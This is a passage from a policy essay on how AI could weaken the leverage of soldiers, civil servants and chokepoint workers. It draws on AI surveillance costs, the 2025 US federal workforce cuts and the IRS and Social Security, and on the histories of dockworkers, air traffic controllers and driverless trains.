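Anthropic had leverage much like that of a soldier who refuses an order, and the strength of that leverage depended on how quickly the Pentagon could find a substitute. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban, and said the agreement included limits on the same two uses. Removing Claude was slower, and the president allowed up to six months for it. A company can therefore delay a government by refusing, but cannot stop it unless competitors refuse too.

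### Holding down a population

Holding down its own people is a different task for a government from fighting another army. It must find out who opposes it, reach them, and keep order in thousands of streets at once, which takes a great many people. In 1995 James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation pointed out that Britain had used about 20 security personnel per thousand inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, a country of 50 million would have a million security personnel. Later studies found no fixed number that guarantees success, but they did not suggest that a government could manage with only a few.

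Informers are probably the easiest part of this workforce to replace. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Much of their work was listening to conversations and reading letters. If 10 million people each sent 50 messages a day, and one officer could read 2,000 messages a day, reading them all would take 250,000 officers. An AI system would read roughly 15 billion tokens (word fragments) a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price that small models reached in 2025, this would cost about 1,500 dollars a day.

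Somebody still has to act on the results. If the system flagged one message in 10,000, police would have 50,000 leads to follow every day, most of them probably worthless. The system also could not read encrypted messages unless the government controlled the phones. A human informer can do things software cannot, such as joining a group and setting its members against each other.

Surveillance technology has so far come with more police. In Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities built a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to flag people as suspicious, the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in the year from August 2016. Many of the new recruits staffed checkpoints and small police stations. Across China, the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software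 after unrest, and that protests were then less likely in conditions that would normally have encouraged them. This suggests that surveillance helps prevent protests, but it doesn't show that surveillance could do so without police.

Robots that could do the police officers' part are much further away. In 2023 New York's police tested a wheeled security robot in the Times Square subway station. It could not climb stairs, officers had to accompany it, and the city retired it after a few months.

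Even without robot police, a government may be able to depend less on human ones. Breaking up a march of 100,000 people takes thousands of officers who are willing to hurt their neighbours, and some may refuse. But if software identifies the 30 organisers the night before, a few dozen loyal officers can arrest them at home.

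## Did AI replace the civil servants the US government cut in 2025?

The US government's civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025. Several of the people behind the cuts said that AI could do the work, but most of the staff left while their agencies were still testing their first chatbots. If the people who said this were right, American officials have begun losing leverage to AI many years before infantry soldiers will.

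### How the cuts happened

On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team that Elon Musk led. About a week later the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department, emailed civilian employees an offer to resign and stay on the payroll until the end of September. Those who turned it down would have no "full assurance" that their jobs would last. A judge in Boston paused the offer for a few days, then ruled that the unions challenging it had no standing to sue. About 75,000 people accepted, and agencies later made further offers.

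On 11 February Trump ordered agencies to plan large cuts. The order also limited them to one new hire for every four people who left, according to Diamond and Davies in *Trump executive order vows substantial cuts under DOGE to federal workforce*. That month agencies began dismissing probationary staff, who are usually in their first year or two and have few legal protections. In March two federal judges ordered agencies to reinstate thousands of them, but the Supreme Court suspended one order in April and an appeals court suspended the other. In September William Alsup, one of the judges, ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had directed the dismissals unlawfully. He did not order agencies to rehire anyone, partly because many of those dismissed had found other work.

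Formal layoffs came next, but in May a judge in San Francisco halted them at about 20 agencies. In July the Supreme Court let them resume without deciding whether any particular agency's plan was legal. Early court victories against the cuts seldom lasted. According to a George Mason University timeline, in February a court stopped the government from putting about 2,200 staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) on leave. By December the agency had 370 employees.

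Musk left at the end of May and fell out publicly with the president soon afterwards. In November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Many of the lawsuits were still in the courts the following January.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, 386,826 people left the government, and Fortune (2026) reports that only about 17,000 of them, or 4 per cent, were formally laid off. Most of the others resigned or retired, often under pressure. An employer that wants to replace people with software would normally choose which jobs to end. The government instead offered nearly everyone the chance to leave, so its employees decided which jobs would be empty.

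### Who left and who stayed

Pew Research Center (2026) counted 2,312,301 federal employees at the end of 2024 and 2,074,649 a year later, a fall of 10.3 per cent. The count leaves out the postal service and some intelligence agencies. During the year 348,219 people left and 116,912 joined.

In 2024, a normal year, the government lost 192,562 people and hired 263,433. In 2025 about 156,000 more people left than in 2024 and about 147,000 fewer joined, so the hiring limits did almost as much to shrink the workforce as the extra departures. The losses varied greatly between agencies, according to Pew.

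| | December 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | 4,895 | 370 | −92.4% |
| Education | 4,273 | 2,453 | −42.6% |
| Treasury (mostly the IRS) | 117,063 | 89,881 | −23.2% |
| General Services Administration | 13,391 | 10,346 | −22.7% |
| Agriculture | 91,047 | 72,049 | −20.9% |
| Social Security | 57,952 | 50,718 | −12.5% |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 451,121 | −6.0% |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 227,584 | −1.6% |

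Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew by 36.1 per cent to 28,272 people, while the department's disaster agency shrank by 14 per cent.

Only some of the job losses by occupation look like automation. Clerical and administrative jobs fell by 17 per cent and accounting and budget jobs by about the same, compared with 6.7 per cent for blue-collar work. But the government also lost 4,038 nurses, whom chatbots cannot replace, and 13,986 information technology managers, whom it would need to install AI. The share of staff with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2 to 10.3 per cent. Agencies dismissed many of these less experienced staff, whatever their jobs, because the law made it easy.

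### What officials said AI would do

The boldest claims came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the government's buildings and much of its purchasing. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE staff there were telling managers they planned to automate a majority of jobs. The Jackpot's *In Chaotic Washington Blitz, Elon Musk’s Ultimate Goal Becomes Clear* reproduces the story's most quoted line, "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". The line came from an unnamed official watching DOGE, so it is weak evidence of what DOGE intended.

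Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology branch, made a similar case to his staff that month. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future*, he described an "AI-first strategy" in which AI agents would write code for all agencies, and he thought much of the government's finance work could be automated. In March, about 1,500 GSA employees received a chatbot called GSAi, which one user told WIRED was "about as good as an intern". Around the same time, Shedd announced that his own branch would shrink by half.

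GSA lost 22.7 per cent of its staff in 2025. In September it asked hundreds of people who had managed government property to come back, after paying them not to work for about seven months.

In April 2025 Anthony Jancso, a technology start-up founder and early recruiter for DOGE, told a group of former employees of the software company Palantir that AI agents could take over work in 300 government roles and free "at least 70k" full-time staff. Haskins and Elliott report in *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* that members of the group replied with clown emojis.

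Gregory Barbaccia, a former Palantir employee, sets technology policy for the whole government as federal chief information officer. In Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (August 2025), he called AI "the number one thing" that would help agencies cope with staff shortages. But he described a modest role for it, gathering the information a person needs to make a decision. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked in the Biden administration, objected that firing experts and then using AI to replace their knowledge does not work.

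In December 2025 Barbaccia said he had yet to see the "whole cloth displacement of an individual" by AI or any other technology, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. This is fairly strong evidence, because he had been promoting AI as a remedy for the cuts and had good reason to mention any success. But his statement doesn't rule out partial replacement. If software lets seven people do the work of ten, three jobs can disappear even though the software doesn't do all of anyone's work. No official count covers such cases, and members of Congress have proposed making agencies report layoffs linked to AI.

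Other technology chiefs expect job losses later. James Wolff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, said at a 2026 event that AI would probably let his agency employ fewer people, adding, "nobody wants to hear that, but I will absolutely do that". Beckie Koonge of the National Weather Service said at the same event that job losses were coming "whether we like it or not". Both were predicting further cuts, a year after the government had lost hundreds of thousands of staff.

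### The tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) started 2025 with about 102,000 employees and ended it with about 74,000. That May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the loss, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026).

The IRS did have useful software. Its chatbots and voice bots, which answer taxpayers' questions, handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But most of this growth came before the staff left. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) explains that the IRS required filing-season staff who accepted the resignation offer to stay until the season ended. The bots therefore worked alongside a nearly full staff in the 2025 season. The 2026 filing season was the first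 without the people who had left.

By then the cuts had damaged the AI projects too. The IRS's research unit had lost 63 people who worked on AI. A second team was supporting 11 AI projects in January 2025, but by May it had lost half its staff and had paused or suspended its work on ten of them. The purchasing office lost over 40 per cent of its people, even though about 80 per cent of the agency's AI projects involved contractors. GAO found that these losses increased the risk that the IRS's AI efforts would fail.

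AI that helps officials may also stop being useful without them. The IRS had a model to choose which tax returns to audit, but one official told GAO that the agency might not deploy it because there might be nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also give the agency less data for training later models.

The table compares the last three filing seasons, using figures from GAO and from MeriTalk's *IRS IT Staffing Losses Delayed Paper Return Processing, GAO Finds* (2026).

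| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days to process an individual paper return | 20 | 16 | 30 |
| Average days to process a paper Form 941 (employers' quarterly tax) | 25 | 45 | 72 |
| Staff processing returns at the end of the season | – | 9,850 | 8,111 |

Delays on Form 941 had already grown by 20 days in 2025, before most of the staff left, so the cuts can't explain all of the later increase. GAO traced much of the trouble in 2026 to two systems that turn paper returns into electronic ones. They were not ready when the season began because the IRS had lost the experienced staff who arranged the updates. One could not process the new returns for six weeks, and the other could not process them at any point in the season.

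The IRS filled much of this gap by sending paper to outside companies for scanning. The companies received 3.7 million business returns, up from 443,000 the year before, and scanned more than four times as many as IRS employees processed. This is the closest the agency came to replacing its staff with machines, but it had not planned the change well. It had suspended work on its own new scanning system in April 2025. In January 2026, after cutting its staff, it still could not say how many people it needed to process returns, because it did not know how much the contractors would scan, according to FedScoop.

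The 2026 tax season went well for most taxpayers. The IRS processed about 98 per cent of the 177 million returns it received, roughly the same share as the year before. Associated Press' *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (2026) reports that the National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the IRS, credited technology and automation with helping to prevent a meltdown. Most returns arrive electronically, and software had been handling the simple ones for decades before chatbots appeared.

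People who needed help from a person did much worse. The IRS answered 59 per cent of calls to its main account lines, 34 per cent of those about compliance and 19 per cent of those from victims of identity theft. These victims waited about 20 months for their cases to be resolved, although such delays existed before the cuts. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that waits on the agency's phone lines nearly doubled.

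Frank Bisignano, the chief executive of the IRS, nevertheless told Congress in April 2026 that the agency had shown it was possible to have "less people and better results", according to Mother Jones' *The IRS is imploding* (2026). But Moynihan reports that in the middle of the tax season the IRS asked for permission to hire 8,000 more employees quickly, and moved about 1,200 human resources and technology staff into service and processing work against their will.

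The cuts may also cost the government money. The IRS collected nearly $5 billion less from enforcement in fiscal year 2025 than the year before, and the Yale Budget Lab projects a total loss of $600 billion over ten years. Ten-year projections are uncertain, but even a tenth of that loss would far exceed what the agency is likely to spend on AI.

### Social Security's telephones

Bisignano also runs the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. The agency lost 7,234 people in 2025, an eighth of its staff, and during the year it expanded an AI assistant's role in answering its national telephone line. The agency says software was soon handling about 40 per cent of calls.

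The average wait fell from about half an hour in January 2025 to under ten minutes in September. This is better evidence that AI did the work than anything at the IRS, because service improved while staff numbers fell. But the agency recorded a wait of zero for callers who accepted a callback, even if the call came hours later. In July it had also moved about 1,000 people from its local offices to the phones, which left fewer people to see visitors. Some callers who reached the assistant probably gave up without an answer, which the average wait does not show.

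AI probably took over a good share of the simple calls to Social Security, such as those asking whether a payment has been sent, which software can answer correctly in seconds. The remaining staff still had to handle calls that need an official to open a file and change it, such as one from a widow whose benefit stopped because of an error in her husband's record.

Faster service does not necessarily mean an agency needs fewer people. The faster disability decisions at the Department of Veterans Affairs, described earlier, came partly from software, but the department had also hired thousands of claims staff after Congress expanded veterans' benefits in 2022. In 2025 it dropped a plan to cut about 80,000 jobs and settled for about 30,000 departures without mass layoffs.

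### A gap to fill or a pretext

One explanation of what happened in 2025 is that the cuts came first and AI is now filling the gap. The Department of Health and Human Services lost 19 per cent of its staff and then listed AI pilots meant to address a staff "shortage", according to a FedScoop headline. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, a technology manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that requiring a person to check AI's work was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. His department had lost a fifth of its staff the year before.

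Rojas was talking about AI tools on computer networks and did not mention decisions on farm payments or food benefits. He would let AI work alone only with few privileges and continuous monitoring, and he called for regulation. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop. One manager's opinion is poor evidence of government policy, but his reasoning could spread to other offices, because a department with too few people to check AI's work can present unchecked automation as a necessity.

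By early 2026 the administration was rebuilding parts of the workforce, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This suggests that AI was not filling most of the gap, because agencies would have had little need to recruit if it were. Newhouse (2026) reports in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that in June Kupor was promoting much the same recruitment methods as the Biden administration had used. Kupor also wanted at least a third of new recruits to be early in their careers, after a year in which the government had dismissed many of its newest staff.

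The second explanation is that the cuts were political and AI served as a justification. The pattern of losses fits this explanation better. USAID and the Education Department were early targets of the president and lost the largest shares of their staff. AI's capabilities could not explain why the government cut nine in ten aid workers while adding 7,500 immigration officers. The Washington Post also reports that the administration rewrote the federal hiring system to reward loyalty to the president.

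The promised savings are also hard to find. The Reuters report carried by KSL found that the government had spent 3 per cent more on salaries since Trump's return than in the same period under Biden. This is partly because people who accepted the resignation offer stayed on the payroll for months. The strongest evidence against a plan to automate is that the government pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). An organisation that meant to replace its clerks with AI would protect the people who could build and run it.

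This explanation can be overstated. Shedd and Jancso seem to have believed what they said about AI, and a government can cut staff for political reasons while some of its members sincerely expect AI to do the work. Trump and Musk presented the cuts mostly as a fight against waste, and AI was not their main public argument. Most likely, politics and a wish for smaller government drove the 2025 cuts, and agencies began using AI afterwards to cover some of the work. AI replaced very few of the people who left that year, but it may now be one reason agencies leave some of their posts unfilled.

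### What the cuts did to officials' leverage

If agencies are using AI to make up for lost staff, the officials who remain may gain leverage at first, because people who are hard to replace can normally ask for better terms. The IRS withdrew some of its resignation deals to get people back, and it could not easily replace its senior technology staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration*. Remaining officials could also slow the introduction of AI. Brookings suggests that DOGE's talk of cutting jobs made employees see AI as a threat to their livelihoods, and that some whose cooperation was essential may have stalled.

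This gain could be short-lived, because staff cuts also lower the standard a machine must meet. Before the cuts, an agency would have compared a voice bot with an experienced official. When four in five calls from identity-theft victims go unanswered, even a poor bot looks like an improvement. An agency might then adopt software it would have rejected in 2024, and after a few years it would no longer have the people or the knowledge to go back.

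The political explanation is worse for officials, because a government that wants to close an aid agency can do without its staff indefinitely. The 4,500 people who left USAID were no easier to replace in December 2025 than a year earlier. They lost their leverage because the president did not want their work done. Tax examiners are in a better position, since every government wants revenue, but even so the administration accepted lower collections to shrink the tax agency.

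Officials also became less able to act together, through measures that required no software. Federal employees may not legally strike, so they depend on union contracts, legal appeals and the power to delay. In March 2025 Trump ended collective bargaining rights for about a million of them, citing national security. In July 2026 unions were suing to restore contracts that the defense secretary had ordered his department to terminate. The following month the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which hears discrimination complaints, proposed to end federal employees' right to a hearing before an administrative judge.

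The courts did little to slow the cuts, even when judges thought the government had broken the law. Some of the dismissed IRS employees with AI skills had taken other jobs by the time the agency tried to rehire them, and Alsup's ruling on probationary staff came seven months after the dismissals. Officials' right to object protects them less if the agency can dismiss everyone in the office before a court decides the case.

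In *AI and Civil Service Purges*, Schneier supports using AI to make government more efficient but objects to the newer idea of replacing principled civil servants with AI agents. He worries about losing the limit that civil servants place on a president, whose orders have little effect until they carry them out. A president can also weaken that limit without AI, by replacing civil servants with other people. In September 2026 Kupor, touring colleges with conservative influencers, called his recruitment drive "a reshaping of the workforce", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers* (2026). Recruits who share the administration's politics would probably do the same work as the people they replaced but be less likely to hold up an order. Officials could then lose much of their power to delay orders even if staff numbers recovered and AI replaced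 none of them.

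## Does automation go first to workers who can halt the economy?

A small group of workers has chokepoint leverage when its stoppage halts much larger activities. Dockworkers, air traffic controllers and train drivers have all had it. The US government could not leave its airport control towers empty for a week, although it could leave most calls from identity theft victims unanswered for months. Employers and governments have an unusually good reason to look for machines to replace workers with this leverage, but these workers are also unusually able to keep the machines out.

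### Why a few thousand people can have so much leverage

Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, distinguishes two kinds of bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are rare or few people are unemployed, and workplace bargaining power when a stoppage at their point in a process stops everything that depends on it. The assembly line reduced marketplace power, because employers could hire people with no industrial experience, but it raised workplace power, because a few activists in one department could halt a whole car plant. Factories that keep almost no parts in stock are even more vulnerable, since a rail strike soon leaves them with nothing to assemble.

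The historian John Womack thinks workers' leverage depends more on their position than on their skill. *Labor Power and Strategy*, a New Politics review of a book built around an interview with him, gives his example of office-tower cleaners, without whom the building quickly becomes impossible to work in. But if the building manager can hire other cleaners within days, the disruption is short. A good position gives workers lasting leverage only if the employer needs a long time to replace them, or if other workers refuse to take their places.

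In work including *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure workers' positional power by estimating how far a stoppage in their industry would disrupt the others. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. According to New Politics, workers in more disruptive industries earned somewhat more but were hardly more likely to strike, perhaps because the threat of a strike was enough. An industry is a crude unit, since it lumps a port's crane drivers together with its accountants. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper presented in August 2026, therefore applies the idea to occupations.

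Coal miners are the best-known historical case. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) describes how, by the end of the nineteenth century, a country's energy moved from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals to its factories and ports. Miners, railway workers and dockers could cut it off at several points. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 pushed the Kaiser towards labor reforms. Mitchell argues that the threat of such strikes helped persuade industrialists and politicians to accept the welfare state and votes for all.

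Governments then looked for a fuel that fewer workers handled. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017) recounts that Winston Churchill, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1911, worried about strikes in South Wales, the only British source of the coal its ships needed. The navy switched to oil. After the Second World War, American officials used scarce steel and Marshall Plan money to build a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean, partly to weaken Europe's miners.

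Oil needs fewer workers per unit of energy. It flows through pipes, and a tanker can change its destination at sea if a strike closes one port. Oil workers could still find weak points. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut a pumping station that supplied fuel to the other stations on the line. They left after two weeks, once the company had surrounded the site with armoured cars and cut off their food.

Mitchell probably overstates the role of strikes in this change. Oil-fired warships were also faster than coal-fired ones and needed fewer stokers, and in the 1950s oil became cheap enough to displace much of Europe's coal whatever the miners did. Still, the miners lost most of their leverage when their customers switched to oil, without anyone inventing a machine that could do the miners' jobs.

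### Why an employer would automate these jobs first

Suppose two workers could each earn 30 dollars an hour elsewhere. A warehouse pays one of them 30 dollars an hour, while a port pays the other 45 because her union can shut it down. If a machine could do either job for 36 dollars an hour, only the port would save money by replacing its worker.

Economists call the port worker's extra 15 dollars a rent, meaning pay above what she could earn elsewhere. The term excludes extra pay for rare skills or dangerous work. Replacing her saves the port 9 dollars an hour, but the economy loses 6 because it spends 36 dollars to free a worker whose labor is worth only 30 elsewhere.

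In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether American firms behaved like this port. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, and compared each group's pay in 1980 with its pay in 2016. They estimated how much of each group's work had been automated by combining the growth of robots, software and specialised machinery in 49 industries with the routine jobs the group held in those industries in 1980.

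If automation only reduced demand for a group, pay should have fallen by a similar proportion throughout it. If firms targeted rents, the better-paid members should have lost more, because they had rents to lose. The data fit the second explanation. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks that machines took over, pay fell by about 16 per cent among its lower-paid members and by 25 to 30 per cent between its 70th and 90th percentiles, compared with groups that lost no tasks. At the very top, the fall was about as small as at the bottom, presumably because firms could not yet automate some of the best jobs.

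On average, automated jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, including 10 percentage points from the loss of this extra pay. They estimate that automation's savings would have raised productivity by 3 per cent over that period, but that 60 to 90 per cent of the gain was lost because firms replaced the wrong workers, as the port did.

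These figures depend on strong assumptions, such as that machines took over only routine work and did so at the same rate for every group within an industry. *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) gives more weight to the rise and fall of workers' bargaining power, which it links to unions, minimum wages and taxes. It finds that automation also mattered, and that its effects depend on those institutions.

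Workers can also earn a rent without being able to halt the economy, for example because their trade requires a licence or because their employer pays well to discourage slacking. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore show that firms had a reason to replace well-paid workers first, and probably did, but not that firms singled out workers who could stop the economy. Fear of strikes would be a further reason to replace workers, which a comparison of hourly wages leaves out. In an interview with the French journal Contretemps, Silver says that companies began reorganising production soon after the Second World War, largely in response to strong unions in manufacturing, mining and transport. They bought machines, but also changed how people worked and moved factories abroad.

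### Why the machines may not come

If the port worker in the example had agreed to keep her job at 35 dollars an hour, both sides would have gained. She would have earned 5 dollars more than elsewhere, and the port would have paid a dollar less than the machine cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that wasteful automation does not arise in models where employers and workers bargain efficiently over jobs as well as pay. Chokepoint workers often have a union to make such a bargain for them, though most American workers do not.

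*Adapt or Resist?* (Parker 2022) compares American unions between 1950 and 1975 and finds that their response to automation depended on how many occupations they represented. Unions with members in many occupations tended to accept it, because a more profitable firm could pay the members who stayed. A union with only one occupation had nothing to gain from a machine that did that occupation's work. The union of typographers who set type for New York's newspapers represented only that occupation, and it held off automation for more than ten years.

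The typographers' strike in 1962 and 1963 shut the city's main papers for 114 days, and several closed for good in the years that followed. In 1974 the typographers let the surviving papers bring in computers in return for jobs for life. The deal protected the existing typographers, but the papers would no longer need to train new ones.

### Dockworkers

In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast made a similar bargain when the technology was much newer. Its work rules required large gangs and made members handle some cargo twice. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the union gave up many of these rules and let employers use new machinery. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year, $29 million in all, into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers.

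The employers got a bargain, because shipping containers soon allowed a small gang to do in hours what had taken a large one several days. But the union also did well, keeping its hiring halls and its control of the remaining work. Fewer people handled far more cargo, so a West Coast dockworker could stop more trade in 1990 than in 1960.

In 2002 the same ports had a dispute over scanners and computers that would eliminate about 400 clerks' jobs. Employers accused the union of a slowdown and locked out some 10,500 workers for ten days, until President George W. Bush obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law on strikes, to reopen the ports. The sociologist Katy Fox-Hodess, quoted in New Politics, argues that the more strategic an industry is, the more likely a government is to step in. The settlement still favoured the clerks, who accepted the technology and kept their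 jobs for life.

On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the East Coast dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike from Maine to Texas. JPMorgan analysts had estimated that a strike would cost the economy between 3.8 and 4.5 billion dollars a day. At 4 billion, each striker was holding up nearly 90,000 dollars of activity a day, while the top basic rate of pay was 39 dollars an hour. Much of that activity would have been delayed rather than lost, but the gap would still worry any employer. The strikers returned to work after three days with an offer of 62 per cent more pay over six years.

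This time the government did not step in. Five weeks before the presidential election, President Biden refused to use the Taft-Hartley Act. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly took the union's side on automation. The contract that members approved in February 2025 runs until September 2030. It prohibits equipment that works without human involvement and allows partly automated cranes only with agreed staffing, including a new job for each added crane of one common type.

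Dockworkers elsewhere have won less time. In January 2016 a 24-hour strike over automation stopped the port of Rotterdam. After further strikes, according to Parker, the dockworkers accepted the port's plans that July in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. On the US West Coast, the union conceded in 2008 that employers could build fully automated terminals, and a few terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated much of their work. Ports have been trying to replace dockworkers for more than 60 years, but US ports still need tens of thousands of them.

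### Air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter week. The strike was illegal. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who had not.

The controllers had expected the airlines' losses to force a settlement, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had spent months preparing. It limited the number of flights and staffed the towers with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike. Well over half of scheduled flights were running within days. The substitute workforce was poor but good enough, and the government was willing to accept years of reduced service while it trained new controllers.

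The FAA had no machines that could replace the striking air traffic controllers. Soon after the strike it announced a large modernisation plan, partly because it hoped to need fewer controllers. By 1994 the projected cost of its central computer project had grown to about 7 billion dollars, and the agency abandoned most of the project. Four decades after the strike, human controllers still tell pilots when to turn and descend.

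The FAA also never fully solved its staff shortage. In 2025 it had about 10,800 fully certified controllers, some 3,000 fewer than it needed. Controllers still could not strike, but they showed twice that they could disrupt air travel without striking. When government funding lapses, they must work without pay until Congress approves more. On 25 January 2019, 35 days into such a shutdown, ten controllers stayed away from two centres on the East Coast. The FAA briefly stopped flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon.

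The shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. As more controllers called in sick, the FAA ordered airlines to reduce flights at 40 large airports, starting on 7 November. Airlines cancelled more than 2,700 flights on 9 November alone, and the shutdown ended three days later. Other pressures were also growing, including delays to food benefits. In both years, the controllers' union told members to keep working. The government yielded partly because of people who had not formally coordinated, and whom it could not easily punish for being ill.

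The 1981 dismissals and the government shutdowns suggest that air traffic controllers' leverage depends heavily on the government's aims. Reagan was prepared to lose flights for years to defeat a union, whereas no president has wanted to lose them over a budget dispute.

### Trains without drivers

Politicians often propose driverless trains when drivers strike. In July 2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, said that London could use them to stop being "prisoners of the unions". Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, and by the end of 2012 the city had converted its busiest line, line 1, for roughly 600 million euros. When a strike over pensions closed most of the Paris metro in December 2019, both lines kept running.

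The London Underground would be harder to automate. Transport for London estimated that the new trains, signals and platform doors would cost about 7 billion pounds. If the network's roughly 3,500 drivers each cost 100,000 pounds a year including pensions, the savings from dismissing all of them would take 20 years to cover the conversion, before interest. The drivers are well paid and can stop the city, but replacing them would still be a poor investment unless the government put a very high value on preventing strikes. Automation costs less on new lines, because a city already digging a tunnel can add platform doors for relatively little.

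Removing train drivers may not remove workers' power to stop the trains either. London's Docklands Light Railway has had computer-driven trains since 1987, but each carries a staff member who looks after the doors and can take over the controls. When those staff went on strike in September 2025, the line closed. Even a train with no staff on board needs people in a control room and technicians to repair it. There are fewer of these workers than there were drivers, and the service depends more on each of them.

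### Who could stop an AI economy?

AI depends on long supply chains that have very few suppliers at some stages. Taiwan's TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips with fewer than 100,000 employees, and a long stoppage there would hold up nearly every AI company. But chip workers have seldom used this power, and the factories already run with few people on the production floor. When several thousand workers at Samsung, the South Korean chip maker, held the company's first strike in July 2024, Samsung reported no disruption to production.

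Electricians have more marketplace power than workplace power, in Silver's terms. The United States has about 800,000 of them, every new data centre needs hundreds, and an apprenticeship takes four or five years. A strike would delay new data centres but would not shut down those already running. It would also be hard to organise, because electricians work for thousands of contractors. But no robot is close to wiring a building, so their employers have no obvious way to replace them.

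The people who run a finished data centre are far fewer, often one or two hundred at a site that cost billions of dollars. Their position resembles that of coal miners and railway workers, except that a company with many data centres can send much of its computing to another site within minutes. Its network is more like Mitchell's oil tankers than his coal trains, so one site's staff have little leverage unless those at the other sites stop work too.

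For now, the rest of the AI industry depends on what AI developers build. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the employees were scarce, almost unanimous and able to move together. They also had a financial stake, since their shares would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

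In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter. They outnumbered OpenAI's staff in 2023, and the letter shows that many AI employees will take a public position together, but it does not stop any work. To have the leverage that OpenAI's staff had, the signatories would have to be willing to leave, and their employers would have to be unable to carry on without them.

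That second condition is becoming less certain. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent at most before February 2025. The company is describing its own product, and the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much it needs its programmers, who still decide what to build and check the results. But if a few hundred engineers with AI could keep a company going for six months, a walkout by everyone else would be a much weaker threat. Programmers could then lose most of their leverage before they lose their jobs, like the bank clerks whose software could do their work almost as well.

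A walkout at one company would also leave its existing models running, and competitors could take its customers, as OpenAI did when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Developers would therefore need to act at several companies at once, during the short period when those companies still depend on them.

Their high pay does not make them a target in quite the same way as the port worker's, because much of it reflects rare skill rather than a rent. AI companies automate research mainly to move faster. Other well-paid staff may be closer to the port worker's position. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that AI agents will take over the planning and coordination that engineers and managers do in factories, and describes this as the kind of high-rent work that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. This goes beyond their findings, which rest on the automation of routine tasks. Zhang also cites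 a survey in which only 9.1 per cent of AI agent systems for industry came with evidence related to deployment.

### Earlier or later?

Employers have tried to bypass chokepoint workers earlier than others, but in most cases the workers kept their leverage for decades after the attempts began. They could demand payment for accepting machines, as the West Coast dockworkers did, or delay the machines, as the typographers did. American dockworkers and air traffic controllers have outlasted most of the weavers, threshers and typists who could be replaced one at a time.

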